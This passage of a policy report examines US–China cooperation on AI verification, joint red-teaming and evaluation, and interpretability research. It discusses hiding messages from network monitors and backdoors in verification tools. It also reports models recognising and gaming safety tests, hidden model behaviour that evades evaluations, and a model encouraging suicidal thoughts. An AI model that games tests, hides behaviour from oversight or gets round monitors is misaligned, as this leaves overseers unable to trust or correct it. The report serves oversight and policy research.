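Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Harack and colleagues want more research on whether it can withstand the most capable hackers. A country could also write a test that secretly extracts details of the model being tested. They propose developing "meta-evaluations" to check that a private test does what its owner says, though they accept that these may never be perfect. Alternatively, a trusted AI system could examine the secret material, give a yes-or-no answer and then have its memory erased, but the company under inspection could prepare material to fool it.

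Nobody has built a neutral centre of this kind. For comparison, the Institute for Progress cites a RAND estimate of \$37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre for running models. That design has one owner, so a centre that two rivals must both guard and inspect would probably cost more.

### Hardware that reports its own use

All these checks depend on records that the developer cannot falsify. The chip itself could keep these records, as Shavit suggested, or separate devices could.

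Chips can provide the most detail because they carry out the calculations. But Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to help add any new feature, and it would take years for enough new chips to reach data centres. Other countries would also struggle to confirm that the feature did only what its maker claimed.

Separate devices are easier to add to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install some of them after only several months of focused work. One device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The taps would store only hashes of the data. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the cluster's owner to send the original data to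 a private facility for checking.

The taps would not prevent undeclared work inside the cluster, but they would make it very hard to get the results out, and a newly trained model is of little use if it can never leave. A gateway device would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the labels computers attach to network traffic. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as hiring a few engineers for a few months, plus modest spending on materials.

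Two firms are already testing verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* describes the company's pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the chips' work. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. The team publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from developers who hope people will adopt their products, but the commitment to publish failures makes Lucid's results more useful to a sceptical government.

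Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features in chips, network taps and sensors. These will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, countries would have to rely on the other three layers, which are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs and interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

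Estimates of when countries will be able to verify rules on what data centres compute are uncertain. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet do so, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, also presents verification as a practical goal. It covers how to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether test results are authentic.

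These reports are not fully independent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, contributed to both the Oxford and RAND papers, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford one. Such overlap is hard to avoid because barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by the Institute for Progress's optimistic estimate. With so few people, the "serious effort" on which the five-year estimate depends has hardly begun.

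### "Pacing the Frontier" and the case for doing it together

In July 2026, the Venice scientists' idea of developing verification methods internationally gained support within the American AI industry. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI development might accelerate beyond human understanding or control as AI systems take over more of the research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development.

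*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. About 98 per cent of those on the 28 July list worked for four American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The signatories disagree about China. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China has shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country saw that people in the other wanted to slow down too. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expected American companies to coordinate fairly easily and thought an arms race with China was a much greater danger. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United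 States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Only 70 signatories left comments, so these views may not be typical.

The letter leaves open who should build the tools. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by thezvi, offers to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", alongside other laboratories and open-source developers. A company can support such work without wanting a Chinese partner. The letter is therefore strong evidence that people in the industry want verification tools, but weak evidence that they want a joint US–China program.

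The Institute for Progress's report, written in response to the letter, also does not propose joint research. It recommends that the two governments discuss which verification methods to use and whether to check each other directly or ask a third party to do so. Each country would then develop its own technology. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes somewhat further and suggests a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and nonprofits from both countries, which could explore joint testing. Amodo cites the 1988 nuclear experiment as a model but does not say who should pay for an AI version.

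Critics replied that China would not slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Verification answers only part of this objection. A reliable way to catch cheating could make a deal possible if both governments would like to slow down but each fears that the other will cheat, but it will not persuade a government that prefers to race. Joint research could provide some evidence of each government's intentions, since one that never intends to accept inspections has little reason to spend money on making them work. Such a government might still take part to learn how its rival's equipment operates, so participation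 would not prove good faith.

### Backdoors and leaked secrets

A partner that plants a backdoor in a verification tool could later cheat unnoticed. Shavit described a similar danger within one country, where a chipmaker and a developer could agree to write firmware that secretly switches off record-keeping.

Working separately does not remove this risk. A country that builds a tool alone has just as much opportunity to hide something in it, and its rival is less likely to notice. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that US government involvement might make other governments trust the technology less. It says several governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it puts speed ahead of foreign acceptance.

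The usual reply, from Harack et al. and Bucknall et al., is to develop the tools in public and offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Experts from any country can then examine the design, which makes it much harder to hide a flaw in it.

It does less to stop a factory from departing from the design. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could destroy a random sample from each batch, but by the same arithmetic as before, they would probably miss a backdoor present in only a few chips. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to compare a scan of a chip's layout with its published design.

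Simpler equipment avoids much of this difficulty. Power meters and network taps do not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory. The design by Cankaya and colleagues has no processor that both sides must trust. Glass splitters copy the light in fibre-optic cables, and the two sides produce any random numbers the system needs with a digital version of a coin toss.

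Bug bounties also assume that people who find flaws will report them. An intelligence agency that wanted to cheat would gain more by keeping a flaw secret than by collecting a reward. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for violating them without being detected, but it accepts that no contest can match a real attack by a powerful state. Harack and colleagues suggest running two verification systems that rely on different technology. This seems to offer stronger protection, since a cheater would need a secret flaw in both.

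Even an honest partner may learn too much about chips or data-centre security. Shavit's neutral inspection site would keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre, and staff could remove storage drives before sending the chips there. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections reveal less. Some conflict between verification and security will remain, because monitoring devices can give spies and hackers new ways in. The Institute for Progress therefore wants separate pilot data centres for verification and for maximum security.

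Early research could avoid most of these leaks by staying out of working data centres. The United States has approved sales of the H200 to China, and Amodo's pilot uses the same chip. A joint test on a few racks of H200s, running public models, would therefore reveal little about American hardware that Chinese engineers could not learn from chips they had bought. Each team would still learn how the other attacks a verification system, which would help a government that later decided to cheat. The Institute for Progress estimates that one rack-scale system would cost more than \$3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions.

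## Proposals for joint testing and shared evaluation methods

Inspectors cannot tell whether a model is dangerous just from how much computing its training used, so someone has to test it. Several American policy researchers want the United States and China to compare their testing methods and, in some cases, to run tests together. Bucknall and colleagues, however, rated evaluation as riskier to share than verification.

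### What Knight, Singer and Castro propose

Knight and Singer (2026) set out the most detailed plan in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They want the two governments to agree on priorities for safety research, coordinate their testing and establish best practices for safeguards. Each side would explain how it looks for risks but not share the details of what it finds.

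Much of the plan concerns red-team exercises, in which groups try to break a model's safety controls. The two countries would compare how they design these exercises and how they use language models in place of human experts. They would also discuss how to find risks that appear only when a model is built into a product that writes code or browses the web. They would not reveal the specific tactics that work.

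Knight and Singer apply the same rule to uplift studies in secure biology laboratories, where people with different levels of training would work on a harmless substitute for a dangerous compound. American and Chinese scientists could discuss how to choose the substitute and run the laboratory safely without revealing how their experts get a model to help.

The two sides would discuss safeguards that work outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an AI agent may do. Knight and Singer exclude any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings, because that access could show a rival how the developer built the model.

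*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) comes closer to proposing joint research. Castro is a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and wrote the article for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Under the plan, each country would keep its own laws. Researchers from both countries would first compare records of incidents, such as a model producing malicious code. They would then hold joint red-team exercises on advanced models, with strict protection for intellectual property. They could also study how to stop people modifying models to get round safeguards, how to detect leaked models, and how to judge the security of the computers that host models.

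Castro argues that none of this requires trust. That is plausible for comparing failures that are already public, but much less plausible for judging the security of host computers, because a thorough assessment would list the weaknesses a spy wants to find. Researchers who want to stop people from removing a model's safeguards also have to try the best known ways of removing them.

The two proposals are vaguer about who would do the work, and neither names a funder or a budget. Knight and Singer suggest experts who are close to government but outside it, such as those in CnAISDA, the Chinese network that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on the fact that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Britain's AI Security Institute could talk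 to each side separately when relations were bad. Castro would put the exercises under either universities or a multilateral body.

Knight and Singer also think China must build up its own testing before an exchange would be very useful. They see a July 2025 study by Shanghai AI Laboratory as a start. The laboratory tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several.

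Their evidence that China would respond comes from gene editing. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of human embryos, and brought many of its written rules into line with those in Europe and North America. But China did this by changing its own laws, without opening its laboratories to foreign partners. The case therefore supports exchanging standards more than running joint experiments.

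### From shared terms to unreleased models

Agreeing on terms is the least sensitive part of evaluation. In July 2026 the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and it succeeded once. Without shared terms, one laboratory might report that the model can carry out the attack, and another that it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Both reports would be right, but an official comparing them could easily misread them.

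Methods for measuring reliably are almost as safe to share. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of success on each attempt. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

Two honest teams could therefore run the same test and disagree about whether the model can do the task at all. Each team would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5 per cent. Long tasks are expensive to repeat, so how to get a reliable answer from fewer attempts is a useful research problem that involves no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest another such problem, the inflation of scores when test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

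Some American and Chinese models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

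A joint team could test whether a filter that blocks a request in English also blocks it in Chinese. The results would be somewhat sensitive, since a list of requests that get through would help attackers. The team could publish the failure rate and give the list only to the filter's developer.

Common software would make results easier to compare. Britain's institute developed a program for running evaluations called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bucknall and colleagues think such general frameworks probably expose no sensitive information. Two countries could use the same program and each load its own private questions.

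Tests of hacking or biological capability are harder to share because their questions can reveal sensitive information, but governments can still publish some of the method. For example, Chinese scientists can read a draft guide from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, on measuring how much advanced AI helps people carry out tasks. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

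Access to unreleased models is the most sensitive kind, partly because it shows a tester how far ahead a company is. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the US government's CAISI test models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Neither Castro nor Knight and Singer ask the companies to give Chinese testers the same access.

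### Why elicitation is hard to share

Testers use elicitation because a criminal or a foreign army may also try hard to get the most out of a model. They can switch off its safeguards or give it better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or more computing power for each attempt.

Some testing methods are harmless to disclose, such as giving a model more attempts, which is already well known to help. But if testers find a combination of prompts and tools that lets a model discover software flaws it would otherwise miss, an attacker can use the same combination. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is very close to working out how to build it.

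A test's scoring can cross that line too. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the software, through reading and changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without reaching the last stage on any flaw.

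A pass-or-fail test that counted only the last stage would have given Kimi K3 a score of zero. The staged score is more useful to a government that wants to know how close a model is to being dangerous, but also to a developer who wants to make the model better at hacking, because training works best when it rewards partial progress. Two countries would lose nothing by using ExploitBench together because it is already public, though sharing a private test with the same design would be much riskier.

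Sheehan proposes weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. This works reasonably well for safeguards, but the safety benefit of elicitation depends on what the developer does with the results. Where direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan would limit the talks to broad approaches to testing, which is close to the limit Knight and Singer propose. Sheehan and Singer have written together at the Carnegie Endowment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had no such connection.

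Shared results are harder to interpret when testers keep their elicitation methods secret. Suppose Chinese testers report that a new model scored 10 per cent on a hacking test, but will not describe how they tried to elicit its best performance. American officials cannot tell whether the model is weak or the testers stopped trying too soon. Chinese officials would have the same problem with an American report.

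Open-weight models could partly get round this. Each country could apply its own secret techniques to the same public model and exchange only the scores. If the Americans got 40 per cent and the Chinese 38, each side would have some reason to believe the other's reports on other models. If the Chinese got 15 per cent, American officials would know to treat low Chinese scores with caution. Neither side would reveal its prompts, although the lower-scoring side would learn that better techniques exist. Either side could also score low on purpose, so the comparison would work only between governments that wanted their reports believed.

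### What allied institutes have done together

Joint testing has so far mostly involved American allies and partners. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, did not include China among its founding members. In a pilot exercise, members ran their tests with Inspect and Project Moonshot, each built by a single country. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has also published a list of key practices and open questions, which outsiders can follow but did not help write.

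On 23 July 2026, less than two years after their work on o1, the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment describes no role for the company.

The simulated network contained about 20 computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven.

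Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone first gave it access to their networks.

The institutes also combine results from many tests into a single scale. They use a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the record of which models solved which tasks. On their scale:

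ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance, or odds of ten to one, and a model 200 points higher has about a 76 per cent chance. The estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

American and Chinese testers could build a shared scale for comparing models without exchanging private questions, provided they both ran enough of the same public tests. China-US Focus has published a call for this sort of cross-benchmarking. It would at least give officials a shared measure of how far apart the leading models are, which matters to any agreement that treats the most capable models differently.

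### Testing Chinese models without China

The American government can test most of the leading Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because their developers publish the weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate these models. According to NIST, CAISI must also assess "adversary AI systems", their security vulnerabilities and any malign foreign influence from their use. CAISI, the natural American partner for joint testing, therefore also gathers information for the competition with China.

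CAISI began evaluating Chinese models in 2025, starting with DeepSeek. Knight and Singer cite US government research finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind leading American models.

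The capability gap has varied by model and subject. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI also found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in hacking than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months.

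GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison and helped with hacking tasks. But CAISI thought it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models, although anyone who runs it on their own computers can still bypass its safeguards.

Open weights also let outsiders check one another's results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CAISI called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own product, so its figures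 deserve some caution. Japan's AI safety institute then tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

The main weakness of testing this way is that it happens after release. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out, when anyone could already have downloaded it. Cooperation could help the US government most by letting it test Chinese models before their weights are released.

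Z.ai has shown that a laboratory can release a model before publishing its weights. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights at first, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. CAISI's assessment appeared on 17 September, after the weights were out. An agreement to use such a delay for outside testing would be modest, but Z.ai would have to accept that an American agency might recommend against publishing the weights.

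Some Chinese commentators see American testing as a tool to use against China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Editors of a Chinese magazine translated the report, and the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) republished it with their introduction. The editors called the report a product of confrontational thinking and said that the supposed threats served to lobby for the suppression of China. They criticized the think tank's proposal and did not dispute any of CAISI's measurements, but their reaction suggests that faster American reports alone would do little to persuade a Chinese audience.

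China is also developing its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. These subjects are less sensitive than hacking or biology, so they are better suited to an early exchange.

Chinese companies have published few safety test results that could be exchanged. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results published by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have run other tests that they did not publish.

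A November 2026 report by the chairmen of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If that is right, the United States needs better methods for finding hidden behaviour. It would be reluctant to develop them with China, because a developer who knew how the methods worked could hide behaviour from them.

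### What Chinese testers cannot check

China cannot test the best American models in the same way, because their developers keep the weights private. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes tested closed American models with safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A Chinese laboratory that ran the same tests on a public version, which has those safeguards on, would record many refusals and could not tell how many of the tasks the model was able to do.

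Some models have no public version to test. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, because of its hacking ability. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it left Chinese officials relying on Anthropic's account of a model that could threaten their networks.

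Washington can already study China's open-weight models without giving anything in return, while Beijing would gain most from a joint program if it included the access that American companies are least likely to grant. Tsinghua CISS notes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement but has not publicly set out a clear agenda for it.

A third country could narrow the gap by testing American models with safeguards off and sharing the results with Beijing. Britain's institute has the skills and has already worked with such models, but it is a close partner of CAISI and co-wrote the assessment of Kimi K3, so Chinese officials might doubt its neutrality. American companies would also have to let it share the results.

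China may find it harder to accept CAISI as a partner in the future. By October 2026 the US government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The move could give the testers more influence over American policy, but it would make their findings look less like the work of an independent technical body.

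## Interpretability, alignment and the proposal to publish openly

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests examining the internal computations of very capable models as a final check before release, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability research, or alignment as a whole, for the four risks they considered. Two American proposals call for the two countries to share some of this research. One covers only methods that do little to make models more capable, while the other asks both governments to publish their latest alignment and control research.

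### How researchers look inside a model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at every layer of its network. Most activations mean nothing to a person individually, because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers and each layer's dictionary has about 64,000 features, with at most 50 or 100 active at once. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as Chinese text.

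To find the feature for a concept, researchers run the model on examples with and without the concept and see which features differ most. They then change the feature while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In one case, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English question. The team found a highly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. This is evidence that the feature helped cause the mistake.

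Such dictionaries are far from complete. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, but he suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and asks whether simpler methods would work as well.

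All of this requires access to the model's parameters, because someone who can only send a model questions over the internet cannot record or alter its activations. Knight and Singer left this kind of access out of their plan for comparing tests.

### Studying the same models in both countries

Researchers in both countries already have that access to open-weight models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to examine why models sometimes slip out of the helpful assistant role that developers train them to play. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Oxford and MATS, a research training program.

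They told each model to play 275 characters and collected 1,200 answers per character. They then averaged the activations for each character and looked for the main way the averages differed. In all three models, the characters fell along a line from fantastical ones, such as ghosts and bards, to sober ones close to the usual assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions on this line correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models, so in this respect the Chinese model closely resembled the American ones.

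Emotional conversations and questions about the models' own nature tended to push the models away from the assistant end. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts. The team then limited how far the activations could move along the line, which reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable.

Alibaba gave Lu and colleagues only what it had already made available to everyone. Its own researchers have used American models in the same way. They used Gemma and Llama, as well as Qwen, to test a method for preventing unwanted switches between languages. Neuronpedia, a public website, now offers the Chinese team's features on its *Qwen Scope* page and also has a tool for the Assistant Axis.

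These studies had no shared agenda or budget, but a joint team could start from the same materials. For instance, an American and a Chinese university could each plant a flaw in a public model and see whether the other could find it.

Some subjects would be awkward even with public models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold things they know. Its experiments include training detectors of untruthful answers on the activations of Qwen and other Chinese models. Censored models make a realistic test because nobody had to train them specially to conceal things. But a Chinese university might not want its name on the results. The terms of *Qwen-Scope* also forbid using it to spread harmful content that violates "socialist core values", and they give the project's owner the final say on what this rule means.

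The supply of suitable models is uncertain too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That is nearly 90 times as many as the Qwen model that Lu and colleagues studied, and few university groups could afford to examine it in the same detail. President Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open-source AI in July 2026, but the Center for American Progress notes that some experts took his remarks about keeping AI under human control as a hint that China might restrict open-weight models. Most leading American models are already closed, and results from open models may not hold for them.

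### How the same research improves performance

Developers use interpretability to make their products better as well as safer. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, it said interpretability could be one of the "core engines driving model evolution".

One of its uses is to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. Such repetition is too rare for ordinary training to correct, so the Qwen team deliberately induced bad answers by strengthening the features linked to repetition, then trained the model to avoid them. Repetition fell sharply. The largest of the three models also gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 points from ordinary training, though it became slightly worse at following instructions.

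*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to use interpretability to reduce false claims. The team trained small detectors to estimate from a model's activations whether it had made something up and whether a proposed correction was good, then rewarded the model for good corrections. Used together with the detectors, the trained version of Google's Gemma 3 was 58 per cent less likely to make things up. A model that invents fewer facts is more useful to almost anyone, including an army, but a measurement based on standard tests would show no capability externality, because the model's scores on them held steady.

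*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers already use findings about models' internal workings to improve the models' performance, and recommends also using these findings to design new training algorithms.

The tools can also do direct harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could use them to make models better at deception or to remove safety mechanisms. The line that Lu and colleagues found shows how easily this could happen, since moving a model's activations towards the assistant end makes it behave better, while moving them the other way makes it more likely to take on other characters.

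Alignment methods have varied effects on capability. *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports a safety method that also raised a model's accuracy in mathematics by about 4 per cent. *ReSI* (2026) applied another method to four models. On a broad test of knowledge, the scores of three models changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points, while the fourth, Ministral, lost more. Because a method's effect on capability depends partly on the model, negotiators could not rely on a single figure for each method.

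### Which safety methods to discuss in unofficial talks

Guest and Williams wrote their 2024 paper on Track II dialogues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They wanted participants to avoid teaching a rival to build stronger systems or revealing how strong their own country's systems are. They therefore advised discussing technical details only for safety methods that do little to advance AI capabilities.

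Multi-agent safety aims to prevent accidents when several AI systems interact. Fairly simple trading programs helped cause the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets, and more capable systems could interact in worse ways. This subject suits cooperation particularly well because the systems may have owners in different countries. Power aversion discourages a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to seek. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when a system behaves strangely or receives an input very unlike its training data.

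The safety methods that a government can share with the least risk may also be the ones its rival is least likely to use. Power aversion and anomaly detection would add little to a rival's capabilities, but their drawbacks give developers a reason not to use them. A power-averse system may be worse at tasks that require influence, and an anomaly detector can slow a system down with false alarms. RLHF is riskier to share, but companies had a commercial reason to adopt it.

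Sharing even a harmless method can reveal secrets if the method depends on the details of a particular system. For example, a developer that explains how it audits a model may disclose something about the model's design or training data. Participants can avoid this by discussing only published research, although Guest and Williams accept that such discussions would be less useful.

They also separate tests of offensive abilities, such as designing biological weapons, from tests of whether a model can evade human oversight. They consider the oversight tests safer to discuss because a country could hardly use its own AI's ability to escape control as a weapon. The distinction is imperfect, because research on whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer may also help developers build better agents.

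Sharing safeguards against misuse raises a political problem. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so a filter that an American team designed to block instructions for weapons might help a Chinese company block political speech. Guest and Williams advise considering what a rival would count as misuse before sharing such methods.

Their paper gives advice about conversations, so it does not propose an institution or a budget for research. It also omits interpretability from its list of safer methods.

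### The argument for publishing even if China does not

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, asked the US and Chinese governments to declare jointly that the latest research on aligning and controlling AI models is a public good, and to commit to publishing it.

The think tank argues that better alignment and control techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage. Keeping the best technique secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. Such a system could harm people far beyond the country that built it.

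The United States might therefore gain from publishing alone. Chinese developers could use the research to make accidents with their own models less likely. They might also build it into open-weight models, which would make those models safer for everyone who downloads them. In simplified form, publishing pays if:

fall in accident risk × harm from an accident > cost of the rival's gain in capability

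This condition does not depend on whether China publishes its own research, though Chinese papers would be an extra benefit for the United States. The same reasoning supported describing nuclear locks to the Soviet Union. But publishing would not reduce accident risk if Chinese developers ignored the research, and the think tank does not estimate how much of it they would use.

The proposal is for coordination rather than collaboration, since it would create no joint laboratory or fund. Researchers would stay in their own institutions and presumably keep their current funders. That makes the work easier to start than a joint program, but it also means the two countries would not choose research questions together.

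Critics doubt that China would act in good faith or that anyone could enforce an agreement. Unilateral publication avoids much of this problem because it does not rely on Chinese compliance. Deciding what to publish is harder. The Center for American Progress limits its proposal to alignment and control because it thinks China has a long record of appropriating foreign technology. Somebody would have to decide whether a result like Goodfire's is alignment research or a better way to train a product, but the center does not say who, or explain how Washington would get private companies to publish.

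### Measuring 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable

Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, and considers it worth sharing even with an adversary. The example suggests sorting techniques by how much they improve safety relative to capability. Sheehan wants both sides to watch this balance closely but does not specify how to measure it.

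An experiment in *Qwen-Scope* shows that results can depend heavily on the measurement. The team trained Qwen3-8B on general examples and then added different sets of safety examples. One set included synthetic examples written to activate safety-related features that the real examples had missed.

| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall safety accuracy | Mathematics score |
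|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% | 79.00% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% | 73.71% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% | 77.03% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% | 82.56% |

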